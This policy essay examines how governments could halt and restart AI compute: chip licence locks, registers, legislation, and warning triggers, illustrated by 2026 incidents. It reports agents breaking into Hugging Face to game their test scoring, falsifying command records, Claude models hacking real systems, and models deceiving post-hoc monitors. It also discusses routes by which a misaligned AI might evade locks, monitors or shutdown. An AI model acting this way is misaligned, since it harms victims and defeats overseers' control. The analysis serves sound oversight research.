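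Getting new vaccines and cleaner indoor air to most people would take more than two years, even with a wartime effort. Research on AI motives has no schedule, and if Barnett and Scher are right that people can tell little about an advanced system's aims, the pause might end before the research produces an answer. Governments could at least use the time to fill the gaps they had when the alarm came, above all by training inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing, since any careful restart would depend on them.

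### Conditions for restarting

Governments would do best to agree on the restart conditions before any emergency, because once the chips were off, every proposed condition would favour some companies or countries over others.

One condition for ending the pause is that investigators can explain what happened. They should be able to reproduce the failure in isolation, apply a remedy, and show that the failure stops. This is good evidence if the failure had a specific cause, such as a training method that rewarded the model for evading its monitors. It is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test, because it might behave well until the test is over. Independent teams could try to provoke the failure in ways the developer hadn't seen, but passing those tests still wouldn't prove that the remedy had worked.

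Another condition for restarting the idle chips is that the authorities can stop them again. They could test this by bringing back, say, a tenth of the chips and then ordering a surprise halt. If operators take a week to comply, or inspectors find clusters that were not on their list, the rest should stay off until the problem is fixed. This test requires no knowledge of a model's aims, so the condition might be easier to agree on than any standard of safety. It also protects against mistakes in the other conditions, because the authorities could halt the chips again.

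Restarting in stages would reduce the jump and give people time to notice trouble. Older models with long records of safe use could return first and large training runs last. If the running compute doubled every three months, a return from 10 per cent to today's level would take ten months, and a return from 1 per cent would take twenty. If it grew only as fast as the world's stock grew before the pause, there would be no jump, but the two returns would take about two and a half years and five years respectively, longer than the pause.

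The legal form of the pause affects whether it is more likely to last too long or end too early. Under Buterin's system of weekly permission, the chips would stay off if the international bodies disagreed about whether it was safe to restart, so a pause meant for one year could last indefinitely without anyone having chosen that. An emergency order with an end date would instead expire if governments couldn't agree to extend it, and the chips would come back on whether or not anyone had dealt with the danger.

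Chip owners would push for an early end, because two years is between a third and two thirds of a typical chip's useful life and they would still have to repay what they borrowed to buy the chips. Several months without an incident would help their case, because many people would take this as proof that the danger had passed, when it might only mean that the pause was working. The officials in charge would face the opposite pressure. They would be blamed if they approved a restart that went wrong, but few people would blame them for medicines that went undiscovered because the chips were off.

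A mixed rule could reduce the risk that a pause ends too early or lasts too long. The ban on running older models could expire on a fixed date unless governments voted to extend it, while the ban on large training runs would remain until governments voted to lift it. Anyone who wanted to prolong either ban could be required to publish which condition was still unmet and what evidence would satisfy it. If governments deadlocked, the services most people depend on would return and the most dangerous work would remain stopped.

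## Building the means to halt compute in advance

Rules for restarting AI chips matter only if someone can shut the chips down. Governments could require manufacturers to build a lock into each chip that stops it from working unless its permission is regularly renewed. They could also keep records of where the chips are and who operates them, and order those operators to shut down. A lock would work in places no official could reach in time, but engineers have not yet built one that a determined owner couldn't bypass.

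### How a chip licence works

A chip licence is a permission that expires. It relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of matching numbers called keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The licence works in four steps.

1. The manufacturer puts a small secure component on or beside the chip and stores the licensing body's public key in it.
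2. The licensing body signs a message such as "run until midnight on 14 March" and sends it to the chip's operator.
3. The operator passes the message to the secure component, which checks the signature and the date.
4. If both are good, the component lets the chip work until that date. If no new message has arrived by then, it stops the chip or slows it until it is useless for AI.

The component needs a clock that the operator can't reset, because turning it back would keep an old licence valid for ever. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version that measures work instead of time. Each licence allows a fixed number of operations, which the chip counts. The operator can bring the next licence on a memory stick, so the system works even in a data centre without an internet connection.

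Licences that limit the number of operations could be slow to stop chips in an emergency. Suppose each licence allows as much arithmetic as a chip could do in a week at top speed. Chips in training run well below top speed, so one with a fresh licence could go on training for three to seven weeks after the licensing body stopped issuing licences. An idle chip would keep its whole allowance until someone used it. Licences that expire on a set date avoid both problems.

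Al Ramiah and colleagues think engineers could have a licence enforced by firmware (the software built into a chip) ready within a year, and could add it to existing chips through an update. A well-funded owner might be able to remove it. Intel already sells a similar service, which turns on extra features in its Xeon server processors after delivery.

A sturdier design, the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), seals the chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. It could also limit the size of a training run. Each processor would attach a receipt to its results recording how much computation had gone into them, and adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model. FlexHEGs exist only as a concept and would need several years of research.

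### Buterin's three signatures

In Buterin's version, every new industrial-scale AI chip would carry a trusted component that let it run only if three major international bodies each provided a signature every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties, but he doesn't name any of them. Any one body could halt all of these chips worldwide by withholding its signature.

The same three signatures would unlock every chip, because they would not name a device. Once one operator had them, everyone else could copy them, so the bodies would have no practical way to keep an army's chips running while a company's stopped. Chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger kept jointly by many computers. That would stop the bodies from giving signatures privately to a favoured user.

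Buterin adds that inspectors could randomly check that chips had the component. He also thinks the nuisance of fetching a signature every week is an advantage, because it would make people resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their laptops.

However, the all-or-nothing rule conflicts with other requirements of a pause. Every locked chip would stop, so the 1 to 10 per cent left running would have to be chips without locks, whoever owned them. Investigators couldn't study the misaligned model unless they had set aside unlocked chips. A restart in stages would be impossible, so hospitals couldn't get their services back first.

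The bodies could partly solve this by signing for a random tenth of all chips, such as those whose serial numbers end in 7. That would allow a gradual return without favouring anyone, but a hospital could resume computing only if its own chips were selected or a cloud company had working chips to spare. Letting officials choose which chips to restore would solve the hospital's problem, but it would also bring back the military exemptions that Buterin wants to prevent.

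### Stopping by default or on command

Buterin's chips stop unless someone renews their permission, while other designs leave the chips running until someone orders them to stop. One of these other designs is part of Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, defends the plan and describes chips with cryptographic software that would let either country halt them at any time.

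A stop command needs a decision and a working communication channel. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials would have to find out first: where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. The chips keep running if the officials disagree or the message never arrives, so a misaligned AI could gain time just by interfering with communications.

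Under a renewal system, either disagreement or broken communications leads to a halt, but not immediately. If the bodies stop signing at a random point in the week, the chips run for another three and a half days on average and seven at most. The AI might know when the licences expire and spend those days copying itself to hardware without locks. Daily signatures would cut the average wait to twelve hours but would create seven times as many chances for something to go wrong.

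Renewal also loses its main advantage if a computer does the signing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approvals could be automatic in normal conditions. Someone would then have to decide to interrupt them, and if officials couldn't agree, the chips would stay on. Requiring people to sign each week avoids this, though after two hundred uneventful weeks they would probably sign without much thought.

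The two designs could be combined, so that chips need a weekly licence and also obey a signed order to stop at once. The order would halt them in minutes, and if something blocked it, their licences would still lapse within a week. The drawback is that a mistake or an attacker would have a second way to stop the chips when nothing is wrong.

### Hardware and law in 2026

The licence idea predates Buterin's essay. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "secure, governable" chips that would not run without a valid operating licence. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, CNAS said that versions of the technology already existed but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. CNAS also said that countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism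 in every cutting-edge AI chip.

Most of the visible progress since then has been in finding chips, which doesn't in itself stop them from running. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has a tool called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers prove which chips they have and where. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would make the tool compulsory for non-American firms that rent out its chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, which would be less than 1 per cent of the world's stock even if each equalled three H100s.

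A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy, since otherwise another machine could answer for it.

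In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review).

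Even if it passes, the bill would not create a way to pause compute. In June, Representative Huizenga (2026) offered the House a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that would give the Commerce Department a year to require location checks and let it record each exported chip's location and user. Under its terms, nothing in it directs the department to require kill switches, to demand physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, so the record would omit much of the compute that a pause would need to cover.

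The department could require stronger mechanisms later, but it would have two years to assess them and another two to impose them. If the bill became law this month, the second deadline would fall around the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points to another weakness in a March version of the bill, which lets the department rely on "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to prevent the same problem.

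The Chip Security Act may pass soon. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add three chip-export bills to the final package. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three.

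### Registers, cloud records and factories

Governments can prepare a good deal without new hardware. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the measures below from high (no technological hurdle) to low (no working prototype). They present the list as preliminary.

| Measure | Readiness | Use in a halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking shipments through makers and distributors | High | Shows who should have the chips |
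| Periodic or continuous checks at data centres | High | Shows whether the chips are there |
| Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Medium | Leaves fewer places to shut down |
| Chips that prove their own location | Low | Reveals chips that have moved |
| Watching for new chip factories | High | Reveals secret production |
| Restricting chip-making equipment and materials | Medium | Keeps others from making unlocked chips |
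| Closing factories in a way other states can verify | High | Stops the stock from growing |
| Checking that new chips contain the agreed lock | Low | Shows that a licence system would work |

The low grade for location tracking may already be out of date, given Nvidia's tool and what the company's staff reportedly told Foster. The low grade for checking locks matters more, because a state that agreed to put locks in its chips would have no reliable way to show a rival that it had done so.

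With a chip register, officials would know whom to contact. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one in which each chip gets a cryptographic identity at the factory and a central database records its owner, location and declared use. Auditors would check the entries against factory output, customs papers and site inspections. Software could flag a chip registered to one laboratory that began reporting from another region. The register would not include smuggled chips, or chips sold before it began unless someone traced them. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start soon because delay makes it harder.

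Under Plan A, buyers would also need government permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to pass inspections of their defences against hackers. Some of this regulatory system already exists. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers and to show that those customers ran the same checks on their own customers.

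Cloud companies need their own records because the owner of a chip often isn't the one using it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest rules that would require providers to verify any customer who wanted more than a set amount of compute, ask what it was for, log the use and report anything suspicious. Banks already do this with money, and the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to do it properly. These records could help investigators find an AI that had rented servers under a false name. An AI that rented a little from each of fifty providers would stay below every threshold, so the providers would have to compare records to notice it.

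Chip factories are the easiest part of the supply chain to control, because only a few dozen can make advanced chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would give them production quotas, like those that limit the manufacture of controlled drugs in the United States. Barnett and colleagues consider stopping production altogether, which rivals could verify from satellite images and electricity use.

But closing chip factories wouldn't switch off existing chips. At the recent growth rate, a year without new chips would leave the world with 40 million H100-equivalents, as many as when the factories closed, instead of 104 million. For an emergency halt, the factories matter mainly because governments could stop unlocked chips from leaving them.

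### How long the locks would take to spread

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has a lock, and that none of the older chips do. If the total stock doubles every *D* months, the share without locks after *t* months is

2^(−*t*/*D*).

The share of the stock without locks falls to 10 per cent after 3.3 doubling times and to 1 per cent after 6.6. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold growth in a year gives a doubling time of 8.7 months, so locks would cover 90 per cent of the stock after 29 months and 99 per cent after 58. If compute instead grows tenfold in two years, as in a 2025 forecast cited by Barnett and colleagues, locks would reach those levels after 24 and 48 months.

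Old chips also wear out. If chips last six years, coverage reaches 99 per cent after 54 months instead of 58, and if they last three, it takes 34 months. The time to reach 90 per cent falls less, to 24 months at the earliest, because most chips in use are young.

Even at these percentages, a lot of compute would stay unlocked. When locks cover 90 per cent of the stock, the unlocked tenth consists of every chip that existed when the locks began, except those that have worn out. If every new chip had a lock from January 2028, halting the locked chips in mid-2030 could leave about 110 million H100-equivalents running, nearly three times the world's total today. Better software would also let each chip do more by then.

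Adding locks to existing chips would help far more than waiting for them to become a small minority.

| Share of existing chips that get a lock at the start | Months to cover 90 per cent | Months to cover 99 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29 | 58 |
| Half | 20 | 49 |
| Four fifths | 9 | 38 |
| Nine tenths | 0 | 29 |

A firmware update is the quickest way to give chips a means of being halted. Owners would have to install it, and some would refuse or later reverse it. The largest data centres would be the best place to start, since each holds many chips and inspectors could check the installation there. For chips that can't take the update, governments could require an off switch at the data centre. Plan A similarly allows cruder kill switches until the cryptographic version is ready.

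Slower growth would make adding locks to old chips even more important. If the stock doubled only every 18 months, putting locks only on new chips would take five years to cover 90 per cent of it. The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If a country made its own chips without locks, then unless its output was tiny, the uncovered share would never fall to 1 per cent.

### How a lock could fail

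The licensing bodies could halt the world's chips by accident. A fire, a strike or a faulty signing machine would be enough if it delayed a signature past the deadline. The table compares Buterin's rule with one that needs only two signatures, assuming that each of the three bodies independently fails to sign in one week out of a thousand.

| | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
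| Bodies that must refuse in order to halt the chips | One | Two |
| Private keys a thief needs to keep the chips running | Three | Two |
| Chance of an accidental halt within a year | 14 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

With daily signatures and the same failure rate, the chance of an accidental halt under Buterin's rule would rise to 67 per cent a year. The bodies could reduce this risk by signing several weeks ahead, but a deliberate halt would then take several weeks too. The two-signature rule looks better on these numbers, but it would require a body with good evidence of danger to convince another before anything stopped.

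Owners might break the locks on purpose. If removing one takes an hour of skilled work, freeing a cluster of 100,000 chips would take 50 people a year, and a surprise inspection would probably catch them. A software flaw is far worse, because whoever finds it can unlock every chip of that type with almost no extra work. A deep cut in compute also leaves little room for failure. If owners secretly unlocked one chip in a hundred during a 99 per cent cut, they would double the compute left running.

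A thief with the private keys could sign new licences, and the chips would accept them. Splitting the keys among several bodies makes theft harder, but the bodies would still need a way to replace a stolen key. Otherwise, one theft could make the lock useless on millions of chips. If chips accept new keys through an update, an attacker can try to forge the update. Manufacturers could instead store a few spare public keys in each chip, and the bodies could keep the matching private keys offline until they need them.

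The rightful keyholders could also abuse their power. Under Plan A, the United States or China could halt chips, or threaten to, during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Buterin's design discourages such threats because a halt would also affect the country that triggers it. That protection is weak in the early years, when many chips have no lock. A military with a large stock of older, unlocked chips could push for a halt and gain an advantage over everyone else.

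The misaligned AI may be the most capable attacker. It could look for flaws in the lock, steal keys, or deceive the people who sign. If AI tools helped write the component's firmware, they could have left a weakness in it years before anyone raised an alarm. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Renewal at least makes the AI's task harder, because it would need fresh signatures every week, whereas it might be able to block a stop command with only a few well-timed network failures. Officials could keep the keys on machines with no outside connection, meet in person to sign, and carry the signatures out by hand.

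Al Ramiah and colleagues want the design of the secure processor and its enclosure to be public, so that every country can check for back doors. An AI could study the same design, but publishing it early would probably still favour the defenders, who would have years to attack the hardware themselves while it was on standby. They would also need a safe way to repair chips already in use, or each flaw they found would remain until those chips wore out.

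## Warning signs that would justify a halt

Four kinds of evidence could justify a halt: a test in which a model shows a dangerous ability, signs that a model is deceiving people or resisting shutdown, a real incident in which an AI does damage, and AI-run research that becomes too fast for people to supervise. Several of these appeared in 2026, and the companies involved have published enough dates to show how long people took to notice them.

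### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who sees it first | How soon | How a capable misaligned AI could hide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous ability in a test | The developer's testers, then outside testers if the developer lets them in | Days or weeks after training, when the company may already be using the model | Do badly on purpose whenever it recognises a test |
| Deception or resistance to shutdown | Staff and software monitoring the model | Minutes if a monitor is running, months if someone has to search old records | Keep its plans out of its written reasoning, or mislead the monitor |
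| Real incident | The victim or the developer's security team | Days to months | Do no obvious damage, or make the attack look like the work of human hackers |
| Accelerating research | The developer's managers | Months, because a trend needs several data points | Hold back its best results |

A test result is the easiest trigger to write into a rule, because officials can name an ability in advance and testers can look for it before anyone gets hurt. But testing for an ability reveals little about a model's aims. Developers want models that are good at computer security and AI research, so a rule that treated those skills as grounds for a halt would soon apply to every leading model.

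Deception is better evidence of a misaligned aim. Developers mostly look for it in a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Resistance to shutdown is harder to observe because it appears only when someone tries to shut the model down. Even then, a misaligned model that expected resistance to fail would have good reason to comply until it could resist successfully.

A real incident is the hardest to dismiss, but by then the AI has already acted.

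### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat.

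OpenAI published its own technical report, which gives most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Trigger it could have met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents, and the on-call team let the test continue | Unauthorised movement inside the developer's network |
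| 5 July | Staff found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal software service and took it offline | Control of the developer's own systems |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Repeat escape after a repair |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible | AI attack by an unknown party |
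| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began containing them | AI attack by a known developer's model |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Any rule that relies on public disclosure |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | |

The choice of rule changes the trigger date by eight weeks. A rule requiring OpenAI to stop its tests whenever agents reached the internet without permission would have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. A rule that required proof of an attack on another company before a halt would have applied on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Yudkowsky and colleagues put the company's first public statement at the end of July, but the company's own date is somewhat earlier.

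Convincing evidence took 55 days from 26 May, or 12 days from the second escape on 8 July, to reach the people who could act on it. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain high-level control in several groups of machines. If they had been trying to survive outside OpenAI, they would have had a long head start.

But nothing in either report suggests that they were. They were trying to pass a test, so a worldwide compute pause would have been far out of proportion. Stopping one unreleased research model in May would have been a minor setback for OpenAI and would probably have prevented the whole affair. Sensible rules would have required that halt early and reserved a worldwide pause for evidence of greater danger.

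OpenAI has since adopted something close to this for its own research. Its monitoring software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. The company expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company is judging the system on an incident it already understands.

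### What the victim could and couldn't tell

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI tools detected the intrusion and then helped staff reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

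It still couldn't tell which model was behind the attack, or whether a human criminal was directing it. Officials can't order a developer to stop a model until they know which developer is responsible. A broad compute pause wouldn't require them to know, so in principle they could have ordered one on 16 July, four days before OpenAI understood its own part. But many AI-driven attacks will be ordinary crime, and a government that switched off the world's data centres after each one would soon lose its authority to do so.

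An alert at OpenAI on 19 July showed no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced some of them. Each company had half of the evidence, and they found the answer by combining it, which took about a day.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic started looking for similar cases only because OpenAI had disclosed one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July staff began reviewing records of 141,006 test runs and stopped all hacking tests. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. They notified the victims on 27 July and published their findings on 30 July.

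The earliest of those incidents dated from April, about three months before the company began looking for them. Once it started, it found them in one day. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting records to share with METR, and Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Nobody contained any of the four incidents while they were happening. Each run ended by itself after 10 to 34 hours of active work.

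| | Three incidents | Fourth incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Earliest in April | January |
| Discovery | 24 July | August |
| Containment | None during the runs, and all hacking tests stopped on 23 July | None during the run |
| Disclosure | 30 July | September |

If a rule had required a halt whenever an AI broke into a real company, the January incident would have triggered the halt seven months late. A misaligned AI could have done a great deal in that time, although these models never tried to copy themselves elsewhere. They had instructions to break into a target, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

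Anthropic took even longer to settle on what the incidents meant. In July, it thought they were closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

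A halt rule that depends on a model's motive would therefore have had to wait another six weeks for a revised answer, which could also be wrong. Officials can establish what an AI did much faster than why it did it, so they would do better to base the rule on conduct, such as entering a system without permission, and leave motives to a later investigation.

Outside testers can help discover warning signs. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this separate case, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

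### When the monitor is fooled

In both sets of incidents, the models did little to hide their actions from people. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or alter the record of their work, but they wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning and seemed to be targeting the automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), summarising his findings with METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

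The agents did learn to falsify records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, they had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples the investigators saw were small and easy to spot. An AI trying to hide an escape would have more reason to falsify records carefully, and investigators might then be relying on a record it had altered.

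The amount of material makes this worse. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they delegated much of the reading to AI, which they describe as often unreliable. If the AI doing the reading shared the suspected AI's aims, or was inclined to excuse its behaviour, people might never see the worst passages.

A monitor can also fail when no AI is plotting against it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that reviewed a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which check actions as they happen and can block them, reliably caught the same kind of behaviour. An AI that knew the first kind could be misled this way could exploit the weakness by writing innocent explanations for its actions.

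Tests before release did not reveal how badly the models might behave. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. In one it has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show how they would behave if they thought the target was real.

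### Acceleration at Anthropic

Faster AI research harms nobody directly, so no victim will report it. The developer has the data, and outsiders learn only what it chooses to show them.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. The history of that threshold shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed it.

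In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of how people used the models. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

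On 5 November, METR published its main finding, an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Anthropic had just told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

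A trigger was met, but no halt followed because the policy no longer called for one. Semafor reports that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, and had adopted more flexible responses. One executive explained that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The threshold was still somewhat useful as an early warning, and METR's judgement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk suggests that crossing it was not an emergency in itself. But if a government adopted the same threshold without attaching a consequence, crossing it would not cause a halt either.

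If the July models had indeed crossed the line, the company took 118 days to say so. Outsiders also have little means of checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern about publication, but it doesn't apply to a few officials reading the full version in a secure room, which they would need to do before they could order a halt.

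The width of METR's range creates another difficulty. With a best estimate of 2, the true speed-up could be about 1.5 times higher or lower. A cautious rule would apply once the top of the range reached 2, when the best estimate was only 1.33. A rule that demanded near-certainty would wait until the bottom of the range reached 2, when the best estimate was 3. If the speed-up itself doubled every year, those two rules would take effect

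12 × log₂(3 / 1.33) ≈ 14 months

apart. Governments would have to choose between them in advance. A misaligned AI could stretch the wait further by doing badly on the benchmarks used to measure progress.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

Even a good trigger would often fire when there was no real danger, because real dangers are rare. The chance that an alarm is right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

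where *p* is the chance of a real danger in a given year, *s* is the share of real dangers that the trigger catches, and *f* is the share of safe years in which it fires anyway.

If a danger has a 1 per cent chance of arising in any year, it would arise in about 100 of 10,000 years. A trigger that catches 90 per cent of real dangers would catch 90 of these. If it also fires falsely in 5 per cent of safe years, it would raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 years. Of the 585 alarms, 90 would be real, or about 15 per cent.

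Requiring a second signal changes this a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first signal's. The table is based on the assumption that every signal is as good as the one above.

| Rule for a halt | Real dangers caught | Safe years with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Both of two signals | 81 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 77 per cent |
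| Either of two signals | 99 per cent | 9.75 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Any two of three signals | 97 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 58 per cent |

Requiring both of two signals, rather than just one, cuts false alarms from one every twenty safe years to one every four hundred, but nearly doubles the share of real dangers missed. Requiring two out of three signals looks like the best compromise here, because it misses fewer dangers than a single signal does and its alarms are still right more often than not.

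Real signals would rarely be fully independent. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought could both misunderstand the same harmless joke. If a false alarm from one monitor made a false alarm from the other 50 per cent likely, instead of 5 per cent, an alarm from both would be right only about 25 per cent of the time. Both monitors could also miss the same things, since a model that had learned to write innocent-looking reasoning would get past them.

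Pairs of warning signs are more reliable when they come from different organisations, because an AI would have to deceive people in both at once, with different tools and different access. For example, a developer's record of what its model did could be paired with a victim's record of what happened to its computers, or a cloud company's measurements of network traffic with a government tester's results.

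The formula's inputs are guesses, and two of them strongly affect the result. If the yearly chance of a real danger rose from 1 to 10 per cent, 67 per cent of the single signal's alarms would be correct, even if the trigger did not improve. An alarm that deserves doubt today could therefore deserve much more trust in a few years.

The false-alarm rate could also be much higher than 5 per cent. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. If any such incident triggered a global pause, there would be a pause every year. Even if false alarms occurred in only half of safe years, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be correct.

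A 15 per cent chance of real danger may still be enough to justify a halt. Assuming the pause works, a halt is worthwhile on average if a missed danger would do at least six and a half times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. People who think that loss of control could kill everyone would readily accept that trade-off. But this calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms, each of which would make governments and companies slower to obey the next alarm.

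The size of the halt should depend on the strength of the evidence. A single signal could stop one model at one company for a few days while investigators looked for a second. A pause across the world's data centres would require independent confirmation. Waiting for that confirmation is risky, because it took four days in July, counting from Hugging Face's announcement, and an AI that was really trying to escape could use that time.

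### Whether a clear warning would come at all

All of this assumes that warning signs would be visible. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would make it clear to everyone that it was time to act. He cited a 1960s experiment in which students filled in forms while smoke seeped into the room. Three quarters of those sitting alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In his view, a fire alarm works because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He expected no sign of advanced AI to do the same, because some expert could always say that artificial general intelligence was still decades away.

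A misaligned AI clever enough to defeat people would probably also see the advantage of behaving well until it could succeed. The first clear evidence of its aims might therefore be a successful attempt to defeat them.

Some people expect "warning shots", failures serious enough to alarm everyone but not to end in disaster, because developers build weaker systems before stronger ones. They argue that for no warning to come, AI would have to go from being too weak to cause trouble to being strong enough to hide all of it, without a stage in between where it causes trouble and fails to hide it.

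The events of 2026 support them on that point. OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into another company, but they left their plans in their notes, so investigators could read what they were trying to do. The companies repaired a good deal as a result. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late August OpenAI was still pausing some work on its models and delaying the release of its next one, Astra.

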